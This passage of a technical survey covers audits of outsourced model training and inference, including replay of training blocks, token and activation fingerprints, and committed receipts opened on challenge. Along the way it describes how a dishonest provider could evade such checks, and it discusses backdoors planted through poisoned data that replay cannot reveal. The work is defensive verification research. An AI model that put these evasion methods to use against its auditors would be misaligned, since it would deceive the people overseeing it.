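| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B (114.9 s) | 2 × 4 | 146.6 s | 28% | 303.8 GB | 29.8 s |
| | 4 × 8 | 134.9 s | 17% | 206.4 GB | 77.5 s |
| | 4 × 16 | 128.1 s | 11% | 178.9 GB | 122.1 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B (62.8 s) | 2 × 4 | 85.7 s | 36% | 201.0 GB | 21.0 s |
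| | 4 × 8 | 76.1 s | 21% | 146.2 GB | 48.2 s |
| | 4 × 16 | 74.0 s | 18% | 131.3 GB | 76.2 s |
| DINOv2-Giant (24.1 s) | 4 × 4 | 44.1 s | 83% | 35.2 GB | 9.4 s |
| | 8 × 8 | 34.8 s | 44% | 19.1 GB | 25.6 s |
| | 16 × 16 | 30.1 s | 25% | 9.8 GB | 74.1 s |
| ViT-Large (6.8 s) | 8 × 4 | 11.6 s | 71% | 6.5 GB | 8.7 s |
| | 16 × 8 | 8.9 s | 31% | 2.9 GB | 15.3 s |
| | 16 × 16 | 8.6 s | 26% | 2.3 GB | 21.7 s |

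Larger blocks have fewer edges for the same amount of training, so the provider hashes and stores less. For Qwen3-14B, the overhead drops from 28% to 11%. The time to check one block rises from 30 seconds to 122, but the larger block contains eight times as much work, so the auditor checks more work per second. However, when training is divided into fewer, larger blocks, a deviation of a given size touches fewer of them, so a random sample is less likely to include an affected block. The TEE's memory also limits block size.

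A single TEE would take about 2.7 hours to check all 80 blocks of the Qwen3-14B run at the largest block size. Several TEEs can split the blocks without using any GPUs.

The alternatives Jin and colleagues tried did worse. If the provider records whole training steps without dividing the model into layers, the overhead for Qwen3-14B is 64%, storage is 553 gigabytes, and a single step no longer fits into the TEE. Training entirely inside the TEE was possible only for ViT-Large, the smallest of the four models, and took 211 seconds instead of 6.8.

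Recording slows training proportionally more for small models because hashing grows more slowly with model size than training does. When a model's layers become twice as wide, the activations passing between them double, but the multiplications inside them roughly quadruple. Other delays, such as waiting for data to reach the disk, also don't shrink much with the model. At the largest block sizes, recording added 1.8 seconds to ViT-Large's job and 13.2 seconds to Qwen3-14B's, about seven times as much, while the training itself took 17 times as long. DINOv2-Giant is larger than ViT-Large but had almost the same overhead with 16 × 16 blocks. It contains layers without a deterministic version, so the provider has to save more of it.

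The runs in the table used plain gradient descent (SGD). AdamW, the usual choice for language models, has much more optimizer state to save, so AFTUNE's overhead is higher with it. At the middle block size, switching to AdamW raises the overhead for Llama-3.1-8B from 21% to 33%, storage from 146 gigabytes to 207, and the time to check a block from 48 seconds to 83. ViT-Large's overhead rises from 31% to 66%. Jin and colleagues couldn't test Qwen3-14B with AdamW because it didn't fit into the GPU's memory.

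Recording low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) adds somewhat less overhead, 16% for Llama-3.1-8B and 13% for Qwen3-14B, because the provider no longer has to hash the full weights repeatedly. Storage falls by 21% for Llama-3.1-8B and 27% for Qwen3-14B. It doesn't fall further because the activations and gradients are as large as before. AFTUNE can also record inference, which has no gradients or updates. With blocks of four layers, this adds 4% to request time for Llama-3.1-8B and 7% for Qwen3-14B, and takes less than a megabyte of storage per request.

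### A complete pretraining run

These jobs took about two minutes or less. The best evidence that a provider can commit to a long run comes from Gensyn, a company that trained a model called Open-1B from scratch. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has 1.6 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 GPUs for about four weeks. Gensyn hashed the training state after each of the 80,957 steps and published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. The record is small for such a long run because it contains no activations. With 16-bit weights and 32-bit optimizer averages, each checkpoint takes about 16 gigabytes, and all of them together take about 13 terabytes.

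Anyone can rerun a step of Open-1B's training on a single machine, which does the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn. Rerunning all of the training this way would be infeasible, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each certify some of the steps until together they have covered the run.

Gensyn copied the state from the GPUs to the main processors and hashed it there, which took about 6 seconds per step however many GPUs were training. This reduced the speed by only 5% on eight GPUs, where a step took almost two minutes, but by 22% on all 48, from 217,400 tokens a second to 169,400. A faster cluster would lose an even larger share of its speed. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of this delay by hashing on the GPUs. AFTUNE already does this and still has an overhead of 11% or more, but it also has to hash activations and gradients. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu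 and Wang, 2026) hashed only the state of a LoRA add-on, and the hashing and the commitments each added less than 1% to the time of a step. So hashing adds little overhead if the provider hashes little data, hashes seldom or hashes on the GPU.

Gensyn had much higher overhead because it made its results bit-exact on different kinds of hardware. Before any hashing, its training software ran at about a fifth of the speed of an ordinary setup. AFTUNE avoids most of that overhead by accepting small numerical differences.

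The hashes were also useful to Gensyn itself. Engineering problems interrupted the run several times, and each time the team restarted from an earlier checkpoint, repeated some steps and compared the new hashes with the old ones. A provider that wants to catch its own faults has a reason to keep such records even if no client asks for them.

### Keeping only the endpoints

A provider can also record far less than AFTUNE requires. In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the provider saves the training state only once every s steps, where s is called the stride. After training, it publishes the root of a Merkle tree over these saved states on a blockchain. Random numbers that nobody could have known earlier then determine which of the intervals between them the auditors open. A committee of auditors, most of whom must be honest, reruns each chosen interval from its starting state.

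Different GPUs round differently, so the auditor's endpoint W̃ won't quite equal the committed endpoint Ŵ. Su and colleagues compare gradients at the two endpoints rather than the weights themselves. The auditor computes the gradient g of the loss at both endpoints on the same batch of data, then takes the difference |g(W̃) − g(Ŵ)| for every weight. It calculates 23 percentiles of these differences, from the 1st to the 100th. Each percentile has to stay below a limit, and so do the corresponding percentiles of the relative differences. The limits come from honest reruns on ten types of GPU, multiplied by three for safety.

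Comparing gradients has an advantage over comparing weights here, because a weight difference of a given size changes the gradient more in directions where the loss curves sharply. If the two endpoints differ by a small amount δW, their gradients differ by roughly H·δW, where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The top percentiles also show a large change to a few weights among millions, which a single average would hide.

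In the tests, the limits rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest intervals even without the safety factor. With the safety factor, the auditor caught every attacked interval when the provider left out a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, computed at lower precision or altered the input data. Su and colleagues also tested a provider that knows the limits and pushes the model toward chosen wrong answers as hard as the limits allow. They tried this attack on 100 predictions of Qwen3-4B, chosen because the model was nearly undecided on them. The attack changed 86 of the predictions when it could ignore the limits and none when it had to stay within them, even at a stride of 2,000.

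To estimate the overhead, Su and colleagues took measurements while fine-tuning one matrix of 24.9 million weights in Qwen3-4B, then scaled them up to a run of a million steps. A committee of five checked each chosen interval. The table gives the total computing time as a multiple of the time for training without an audit.

| Share of intervals audited | Stride 1 | Stride 100 | Stride 500 | Stride 2,000 |
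| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8.21 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| 5% | 16.47 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.14 |
| 10% | 26.80 | 1.53 | 1.32 | 1.28 |
| 15% | 37.12 | 1.76 | 1.48 | 1.42 |

For a given share, the committee reruns about the same number of steps at every stride, but a long stride gives it far fewer endpoints to load and authenticate. The provider saves even more time. At stride 1, about five times the training time remains after subtracting the training itself and the committee's hours from the totals. The provider must be spending that time committing to a new state after every step. At a stride of 2,000, almost none of it remains.

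The storage falls in proportion, from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the provider logs rounding decisions so that the auditor can round the same way and get identical results. Su and colleagues estimated that, for the same job, this method would have 4.75 times OVIG's verification overhead and need about 1,149 times the storage.

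The setting favors OVIG because the provider trained less than 1% of the model's weights, which kept the endpoints tiny, while the rounding log has to cover the computation through the entire model. If the provider trained all 4 billion weights in the same way, the endpoints would take up about 160 times as much space, or 8 terabytes. That is still modest for a million steps. AFTUNE would use that much storage in fewer than 6,000 steps of Qwen3-14B.

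But OVIG requires giving the auditors the model, the training data and the opened states, so a provider that keeps its weights secret can't use it. The auditors also need GPUs that can run the full model for the whole interval, whereas AFTUNE checks a few layers at a time on an ordinary processor. If an interval fails, they learn only that something went wrong within its 2,000 steps.

The guarantee is also narrower, because Su and colleagues claim to catch only deviations that show up in the gradients, and they exclude attacks on the optimizer state. By their formula, changing the weights in a direction where the loss is flat makes H·δW close to zero, so the change would hardly register. They also set their acceptance limits empirically, so the limits may not suit a different model or dataset. When they applied limits set on mathematics problems to general instructions, they rejected 1.1%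 of honest intervals.

Finally, OVIG depends on the provider caring about money. The provider has to put down a deposit, which it loses if an audited interval fails. In the example above, Su and colleagues calculate that a deposit of about $490 is enough to make cheating unprofitable if the committee audits 5% of intervals, and about $2,440 if it audits 1%. A provider that wants to plant a backdoor for political reasons might be willing to lose either sum.

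### What replay cannot show

An auditor who reruns training on bad data gets the same bad model. Suppose a client collects its training data from the web, where somebody has planted documents to create a backdoor. The client hashes the data, the provider trains on it as agreed, and every block passes the audit, but the finished model still has the backdoor.

A poisoning attack may not take many documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on datasets of 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed for a successful attack stayed nearly the same. Poisoned documents were therefore about 43 times as rare in the largest dataset as in the smallest, and correspondingly harder to find by sampling the data. In REPLAYAUDIT, Xia and colleagues explicitly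 exclude harmful data that the client has committed to.

The commitment still helps in such a case. Donaghy and colleagues concede that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases, but argue that it lets the auditor be certain which biases may be present. If someone later discovers a backdoor, investigators can search the committed data for its source, and nobody can have deleted the examples in the meantime. They would need to know what to look for, since Open-1B's dataset has 332 million documents.

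The base model has a similar problem. AFTUNE's chain of checks ends at the hash that the provider published before the contract. Publishing the hash that early stops the provider from tampering with the base model to harm one particular client. But a backdoor meant for all clients could already be in the model when the provider hashes it, and replaying the fine-tuning would not reveal it.

An auditor also cannot replay training that the provider never recorded. A provider could train a second model on different data alongside the audited job and use that model to answer the client's prompts. The training audit would still pass, so the auditor has to check the answers to catch the switch.

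## The case for checking inference from its outputs and small fingerprints

A provider that swaps in a cheaper model to save money usually does it for every customer, because the savings come from volume. Every reply then carries traces of the swap, so an auditor can find it by checking a few replies closely. On this view, the provider doesn't have to prove each computation or store terabytes of intermediate values. In the lightest method, it keeps only prompts, replies and random seeds, and an auditor can detect heavily compressed weights from a few hundred tokens. Karvonen and colleagues point out that generating text costs a few dollars per million tokens, so even 10,000 tokens cost only cents.

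### One pass over a finished reply

The auditor already has the reply, so it can score every token in one parallel pass, while the provider needed a new pass for each token. This saves time because the GPU must read all the weights from memory on every pass, and it spends most of generation waiting for them.

Estimates of the compute this pass needs differ widely. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of independent machines that serve a model and check each other, and estimates that checking takes about 1% of the compute used for inference. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of checking at three to five times that of generation, which implies that checking a token takes 20% to 33% of the compute needed to generate it.

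The 1% comes from a formula, not a measurement. The formula divides the prompt's tokens by all tokens and sets the result to 0.01. Wang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight model with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token reply, for which the formula would give 80%. They measured 1,278 milliseconds for inference and 33 for the check, which is 2.6% of the inference time.

Even the 2.6% figure comes from comparing waiting times for one request, which reflect the computing work only if that request has the GPU to itself. The 33 milliseconds may also understate the work, because several machines can share a check, each processing some of the model's layers. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found that generating a token on a single consumer GPU took 11 to 39 times as long as reading one.

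A busy service, by contrast, generates tokens for many customers in the same step. It reads the weights once for all of them, which removes much of generation's disadvantage. Karvonen and colleagues take their figure from Erdil's *Inference economics of language models* (2025), which models this kind of serving at scale.

The length of the prompt matters too. If generating a token costs r times as much as reading one, then checking a reply of G tokens to a prompt of P tokens costs this fraction of the original inference:

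(P + G) / (P + r·G).

With r = 4, a 100-token prompt and a 2,000-token reply, checking the reply costs 26% as much as the original inference. With the lengths in Wang and colleagues' test, the figure is 63%, because the auditor saves nothing on the prompt, which the provider also read in parallel. An auditor of a large commercial service should therefore expect each check to cost at least a quarter as much as the original inference. Checking one reply in a hundred would still add less than 1% to the total cost.

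### Fixing the random numbers

Chat services choose tokens partly at random, so an honest provider could have returned many different replies. An auditor who doesn't know the random numbers can only judge how plausible the text is for the model the provider promised. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average surprise of the reply's tokens under that model.

Karvonen and colleagues found that a check based on cross-entropy, which measures how surprising a model's replies are, is easy to fool. Compressing the weights to 4 bits makes the replies slightly more surprising, but lowering the temperature, the setting for how random the model's choices are, makes them less surprising. When they lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.89, the two effects canceled out and the check detected the compression little better than guessing.

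Their own method, Token-DiFR, published in November 2025, has both sides use the same random seed. It builds on Gumbel-Max sampling, which vLLM and most other modern serving programs use. The model gives each possible token i a score ℓᵢ, called a logit. The program then uses the seed to draw a random number gᵢ for each token from the Gumbel distribution (it takes a random u between 0 and 1 and computes −log(−log u)), multiplies it by the temperature T and adds it to the logit:

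zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ.

The token with the highest total wins. Over many draws, each token wins at a rate equal to its probability under the model. But a given seed produces the same random numbers every time, so only a difference in the logits can change the winner.

The auditor computes the logits in one parallel pass, adds the same random numbers and finds its own winner, t̂. If the provider returned the token t*, its score is

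δ = min(z(t̂) − z(t*), Δmax),

where Δmax is a cap that keeps a few extreme values from dominating the average. A token that the agreed sampling settings rule out altogether gets the maximum.

Suppose the text so far is "The sky is", the temperature is 1 and there are three candidates:

| Token | Probability | Logit | Random number | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| blue | 55% | 2.0 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
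| clear | 33% | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| gray | 12% | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

The auditor's winner is "clear". A provider scores 0 for returning "clear", 0.2 for "blue" and 2.0 for "gray". The honest model outputs "gray" about one time in eight, but not with these random numbers.

The 0.2 for "blue" is weaker evidence. A compressed model with logits of 2.2 for "blue" and 1.4 for "clear" would have picked "blue", but so might an honest model with unusually large rounding differences. *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) shows that if no logit differs by more than ε between the two sides, they can pick different tokens only when the top two totals are within 2ε of each other. For "blue" to win here, at least one logit must be off by 0.1 or more. The auditor therefore averages the scores of many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

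### What a few hundred tokens reveal

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, generating up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts. In most honest setups, over 98% of the tokens matched the auditor's exactly. With 4-bit weights, 92% to 93% matched. Even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% matched, since a model is often nearly certain of the next token, so a single token gives the auditor very little evidence.

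They measure detection by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUC is the chance that a random batch of tokens from a deviating provider has a higher score than a random batch from an honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. It includes a server that stores its attention cache (values kept from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them) in 8 bits instead of 16, which is a subtler deviation than using 4-bit weights. The "strict" columns count only cutoffs that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches.

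| Tokens | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, strict | 8-bit cache, AUC | 8-bit cache, strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Karvonen and colleagues' main result is an ordinary AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights within 300 tokens. An auditor who has to avoid false accusations would want closer to 1,000 tokens, which is still only a few replies.

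Shared random numbers also work outside the lab. Fanucci and El Hassani used them on Reliquary, an open network that pays strangers to generate text for training a 9-billion-parameter model. Over 11 days, 161 accounts supplied 15.75 billion tokens. The trainer has to run the model over this text anyway, so the check added almost no computation.

In lab tests, they counted matches only at positions where the model gave no token a probability of 99% or more. Honest runs on five types of GPU had match rates within 0.0006 of each other, while 4-bit models matched at only about 85.5% of these positions, below the network's minimum of 90%. The minimum is necessary even though the network pays only for matching tokens. Without it, a 4-bit model on an RTX 3090 would earn 59% more per second, because its extra speed outweighs the unpaid tokens. From a single reply, Fanucci and El Hassani could recognize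 8-bit weights with an AUC of at least 0.98, but an 8-bit cache with an AUC of only 0.55. This fits the table above, in which the cache takes thousands of tokens to detect.

At a temperature of zero the model always picks the most probable token, so the auditor doesn't need a seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this to audit five public services for Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq scored close to the 16-bit model and SiliconFlow close to an 8-bit one, as each advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further away, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap. A high score shows that a service departs from the auditor's specification but doesn't identify the cause.

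### When honest machines disagree

An auditor often has different GPUs from the provider, or has to accept several kinds. Changing the GPU made almost no difference for the two 8-billion-weight models, but Qwen3-30B-A3B was much noisier. An honest run on one A100 matched the auditor's H200 on 97% of tokens, no better than a run with 8-bit weights. When Karvonen and colleagues served the model with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, only 95% of tokens matched. They left those runs out of their honest baseline because the differences were as large as those from an 8-bit cache.

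This may be because Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small numerical difference can send a token to a different block of weights.

When the baseline included honest runs from several GPU setups, the average score still detected 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache but missed two small deviations on this model: a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and a simulated bug that, for 1% of tokens, picked at random between the two most probable candidates. When the auditor used the same GPU type, configuration and software as the provider, it detected both deviations within a few thousand tokens.

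Counting only the most extreme scores also helps, because the bug causes a few very large gaps that an average would dilute. Karvonen and colleagues used this method to detect the bug perfectly from 10,000 tokens, even on mixed hardware. Auditors can run several such tests on the same data with little overhead.

### Fingerprints of internal values

A model's internal values can show small differences in computation even when the output tokens match, so an auditor who can see some of those values needs far fewer tokens. Wang and colleagues compared 3,584 internal values of the same model on an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090. Of these, 1,240 were identical and almost all the others were close. When the Nvidia card ran a 4-bit version instead, only 29 were identical.

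Sending all the values would take too much bandwidth. With 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, one layer's values for 32 tokens come to 262 kilobytes. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token. For every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the last layer and stores a polynomial that passes through them, with each value's position as the input. The auditor runs its own pass, finds the largest values and checks whether the polynomial gives nearly the same numbers at those positions.

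Activation-DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' second method, summarizes all the values instead of selecting the largest. Both sides use a shared seed to generate k random directions, and the provider projects each token's internal values a onto them:

f = P·a,

where P is a matrix with k rows. If k is 8, the fingerprint is eight numbers, each a different weighted sum of all 4,096 values. The auditor computes its own fingerprint f̂ and measures the distance ‖f − f̂‖. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so internal values that are far apart almost always give fingerprints that are far apart.

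This method detected 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B from two tokens with an AUC of 0.9997. Under the strict standard, the AUC was 0.985 with two tokens and 1.000 with four. Detecting the 8-bit cache took about 16 tokens, compared with 10,000 for Token-DiFR.

The next table gives the bytes per token each kind of fingerprint needed to detect an 8-bit cache from 32 tokens with a strict AUC of at least 0.999.

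| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both sides on H200 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, both sides on H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100, auditor on H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

Mixed hardware makes the fingerprints for Qwen3-30B-A3B 26 times as large with Activation-DiFR and 57 times as large with TOPLOC. Still, a fingerprint of 32 bytes per token totals 32 kilobytes for a thousand-token reply, far less than the 18.78-megabyte proof that FlashProve produces for a request of about that length.

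The two teams disagree about whether TOPLOC detects compression. Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy at recognizing changes of precision, but only between 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and they say that the margin for 8-bit is small. Karvonen and colleagues write that TOPLOC's threshold fails on minor deviations such as quantization, but when they fitted a cutoff to each model, its fingerprints revealed both 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache. So the fingerprints contain the necessary information, and the weakness is TOPLOC's use of a single threshold for all models.

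The training run in *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC to check text from untrusted machines. Its verifiers could check a batch up to 100 times faster than the machines had generated it. They could reduce the work further by checking only a random sample of batches.

### Text that fits the model but didn't come from it

A fingerprint shows that the right model processed a text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider can have a small model write the reply and then run the promised model once over the prompt and reply together. That pass produces genuine fingerprints, and both TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR would accept them.

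Karvonen and colleagues argue that this gains a provider little, because it still has to pay to run the full model. That seems too optimistic, because the provider can use the same parallel pass as the auditor, which by their figure costs a fifth to a third as much per token as generation. Even after paying for the small model, the provider could save a lot on long replies.

The remedy is to check the choice of tokens too. Wang and colleagues list this attack and counter it by testing whether the promised model would have picked the tokens in the reply. Token-DiFR does the same for random sampling, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining it with fingerprints when the stakes are high. The verifiers in *INTELLECT-2* ran separate checks on sampling.

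Speculative decoding is a legitimate technique that resembles the attack. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass and replaces those it wouldn't have picked. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested Token-DiFR on speculative decoding, but for a common version they expect that the provider would have to record whether the large model accepted, replaced or added each token.

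A newer version may not need such records. Zeng and Zanette (2026), in *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think*, fix the Gumbel numbers for each position before the small model starts drafting, which makes decoding up to 24.6% faster than strong existing methods. When the small model drafts a tree of possible continuations, the final text is identical to what ordinary sampling would produce with the same numbers. An auditor could presumably apply Token-DiFR unchanged to such text, although Zeng and Zanette didn't design their method for auditing.

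A careful cheat might still get through by keeping the small model's token whenever the gap to the correct token is small, and staying just under the auditor's limit. Fanucci and El Hassani say they can't guarantee detecting a cheat who does this.

### Access to the weights and the seed

Customers of open models can run Token-DiFR and fingerprint checks themselves, but customers of closed models lack the weights and must rely on a trusted party that has them. Wang and colleagues replace this single party with machines chosen at random from a network in which most machines must be honest, but the chosen machines also hold the model.

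Some tests need only a trusted service for comparison. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) asks a model many times for something like a random number between 1 and 100, then identifies the model by its pattern of answers, which differs from one model to another. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services for the open model gpt-oss-120B with a trusted 16-bit one. The 16-bit services averaged 99.7 on a similarity scale, while those labeled as 8-bit or "turbo" averaged 92.1. Tests like these can expose a substituted model without access to its weights. But they check only the answers to test questions, so a provider that recognizes the questions could use the right model just for those.

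The seed is easier to share than the weights, since vLLM already lets clients set one for each request. The provider also has to disclose its sampling code, usually a few dozen lines, or adopt a standard version. If it does neither, the auditor can use cross-entropy instead, but this needs roughly five to ten times as many samples to detect quantization and is vulnerable to the temperature trick. Testing at temperature zero removes the need for a seed, but a dishonest provider could serve the full model for those requests and a cheaper one for all others.

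A provider that picks its own seed could generate several replies with different seeds and send the one it prefers, and any of them would pass. On Reliquary, the coordinator derives the random numbers from a secret, the prompt and the position of each token, so a machine can't generate a reply again with different numbers. It can only withhold a whole group of replies and lose the payment.

Finally, the small samples suffice only to detect deviations that affect most replies. When an auditor averages scores over 10,000 tokens, one altered reply can go unnoticed. Scoring that reply separately would reveal a crude alteration, since even a wrong seed becomes obvious within about 100 tokens. But the auditor would have to pick that reply from among millions. It would also need a commitment to each response to know that the text it is checking is the text the customer received.

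## The case for committing to each response and opening it on challenge

An inference audit fails if the provider can prepare evidence after learning that someone is checking. An earlier scheme, SVIP, has this weakness because the auditor gets its reply first and then asks for a summary of the model's internal values. The provider can therefore serve everyone from a cheap model and run the promised one only to answer the auditor. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, tested this attack on a scheme modeled on SVIP, and every substitute model went undetected.

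The remedy is to make the provider commit to each reply by sending a short hash of values from the computation before it learns whether anyone will ask to see them. If it used a cheap model, it has to open that model's values when challenged. In Liu's tests on models of up to 9 billion weights, the auditor recognized all 17 substitutes this way. The provider could still cheat by running both models and committing to values from the right one. On Liu's server that took 97% as much time as honest service, but the saving could be larger elsewhere, so the auditor should also check the choice of tokens, as with fingerprints.

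Committing to each response adds little overhead. Liu measured a slowdown of at most 2.1% when the provider handled 32 requests at once, and the evidence took up 224 bytes per request. The check can be slow because few replies need it. If an auditor checks one request in 100,000, a check that takes 900 times as long as the original inference adds less than 1% to the total running time. A customer who suspects a reply can also challenge it, and the provider can't claim to have sent a different one.

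### Who chooses what to open

In the proof systems described earlier, the provider generates its own challenges by hashing its messages. This is safe because a false proof has almost no chance of passing, however often the provider tries. Cheating is much more likely to succeed when an audit opens only a sample of the record. The provider can forge part of the record, hash it and see which parts the hash selects. If the forged part is among them, the provider can change something trivial and try again.

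In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) timed this attack on GPT-2 at 12.5 milliseconds per attempt. If sampling had a 99% chance of catching the forgery, the provider would need 100 attempts on average, which would take about 1.25 seconds.

The challenge therefore has to come from the auditor or a public source of random numbers, and only after the provider has registered its commitment. Lim and Yong add that the provider may register only one commitment per request, since otherwise it could register many and use whichever turned out most favorable. The rules must also cover refusals, because a provider that dislikes a challenge can claim to have lost the file.

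### Freivalds' check

Freivalds' check, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, tests a claimed matrix product without redoing the multiplication.

Suppose the provider claims that W·X = Y, where (with a semicolon between rows)

- W = [1 2; 3 4]
- X = [5 6; 7 8]
- Y = [19 22; 43 50]

The auditor picks two random numbers, say r = (2, 5), and adds twice the first row to five times the second.

1. Combining the rows of W gives r·W = (2·1 + 5·3, 2·2 + 5·4) = (17, 24).
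2. Multiplying this by X gives (17·5 + 24·7, 17·6 + 24·8) = (253, 294).
3. Combining the rows of Y gives (2·19 + 5·43, 2·22 + 5·50) = (253, 294).

The results match, so the auditor accepts. If the provider had claimed 51 instead of 50, step 3 would have given 299 instead of 294.

The check saves nothing on matrices this small. But for two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million.

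The provider must not know r when it commits to Y. If it knew r was (2, 5), it could raise the 22 by 5 and lower the 50 by 2, and the errors would cancel, since 2·27 + 5·48 is still 294. If the provider commits without knowing r, and the auditor draws the entries of r at random from a finite field with p elements, a wrong product has at most a 1/p chance of passing.

The auditor also needs the weights themselves to compute r·W. Lim and Yong point out that a commitment to secret weights isn't enough, and their software includes Freivalds' check only as a separate diagnostic. An exact check also requires whole numbers, because rounding would make the two sides differ slightly.

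### CommitLLM

*CommitLLM* builds a complete audit around Freivalds' check, for models whose weights anyone can download. The software company LambdaClass developed it with researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems. Their test models store weights and activations as 8-bit integers, which makes the matrix products exact.

1. Before any requests, the auditor hashes the public weights into a Merkle tree, draws secret random vectors r and computes r·W for the model's matrices.
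2. The provider runs the model normally, keeps some of the internal values and sends a receipt with each reply. The receipt commits it to those values and to the prompt, the settings, the sampling randomness and the number of tokens.
3. If the auditor challenges the reply, it names tokens and layers, and the provider opens the values for them.
4. For each matrix, the auditor checks that (r·W)·x equals r·y, where x is what went into the matrix and y what came out. It recomputes the small steps between matrices and repeats the choice of the token.

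Because the auditor has r·W ready, the check in step 4 needs only 8,192 multiplications for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, while multiplying that matrix by one token's activations takes about 17 million. For Llama 70B, a routine audit of 10 layers takes about 1.3 milliseconds per challenged token on an ordinary processor, and a full audit of one token takes about 10 milliseconds. A routine audit of every token in a 1,000-token reply would take about 1.3 seconds.

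On the tokens it opens, the auditor can use exact checks rather than statistics to detect wrong weights, changed settings or a different rule for picking words. The exception is the inside of the attention mechanism, which runs in 16-bit floating point and doesn't give identical results on every GPU, so the auditor recomputes it and allows a small difference. In contexts of more than 1,000 tokens, over 99.8% of the values were at most one step apart on the 8-bit scale. The largest difference was 8 steps for a small Qwen model (7 billion weights) and 9 for a small Llama model (8 billion). A provider could presumably alter attention a little without leaving this range. *ProvableWorldModel*, which adapts CommitLLM to a model that predicts the results of actions, removes the need for this tolerance by using whole numbers throughout.

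Routine audits can also miss false entries in the attention cache. Each token depends on the cache from all earlier tokens, but a routine audit opens only a sample of it. To check the rest, the auditor must order a deep audit, which opens everything.

The reported overhead of 12% to 14% covers only recording values during generation. LambdaClass measures the overhead of committing to those values separately and describes it as the larger of the two, which would bring the total to more than twice the reported figure. In the prototype, committing delays the reply, though a provider could probably do it later. The provider must also store the recorded values for as long as customers may challenge a reply, and LambdaClass counts this storage among the main overheads.

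### IMMACULATE

A company that keeps its weights secret can't let an auditor compute r·W. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit for such companies that tests how far the served model deviates from the promised one.

1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision version of its model.
2. For each request, it logs the scores behind every choice the model makes. These are the choices of tokens and, in a mixture-of-experts model, of the blocks that process them. It sends the reply, the token count and a hash of the log.
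3. The auditor sends prompts that look like any customer's. Once it has a reply, it reveals who it is and demands a proof.
4. The provider runs the full-precision model over the same reply, forcing it to make the same choices, and measures the distance between the logged scores and the full-precision ones at each step.
5. It proves that the log matches the hash and leads to this reply and token count, and that it computed the distances correctly. The auditor sees the distances but not the weights.

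One measure of distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one prediction into the other. If the served model gives "blue" 60% and "clear" 40%, and the full-precision model gives them 50% each, the distance is 0.1. When Guo and colleagues served LLaMA3-70B honestly in 16 bits, 0.017% of steps exceeded a distance of 0.1. That figure rose to 1.7% when they served the model in 8 bits, and to 11% when they replaced it with an 8-billion-weight model.

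The auditor flags a reply if too many of its steps exceed a limit. Guo and colleagues set the limits so that fewer than one honest reply in 100,000 should fail, a rate they extrapolated because they tested only thousands of requests. With these limits, the auditor flagged 42% to 99% of replies from smaller models, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of replies computed in 8 bits. A few thousand audited requests are enough to catch a provider that compresses a tenth of its traffic. A customer who challenges a single reply learns much less, because a compressed reply will usually pass.

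The log reduces throughput by 0.3% to 1.0% and takes up about a kilobyte per token. It can be this small because the provider may store only the identities of the top-ranked candidates, typically about 20, instead of a score for every word in the vocabulary. If nobody requests an audit within a set period, the provider deletes the log.

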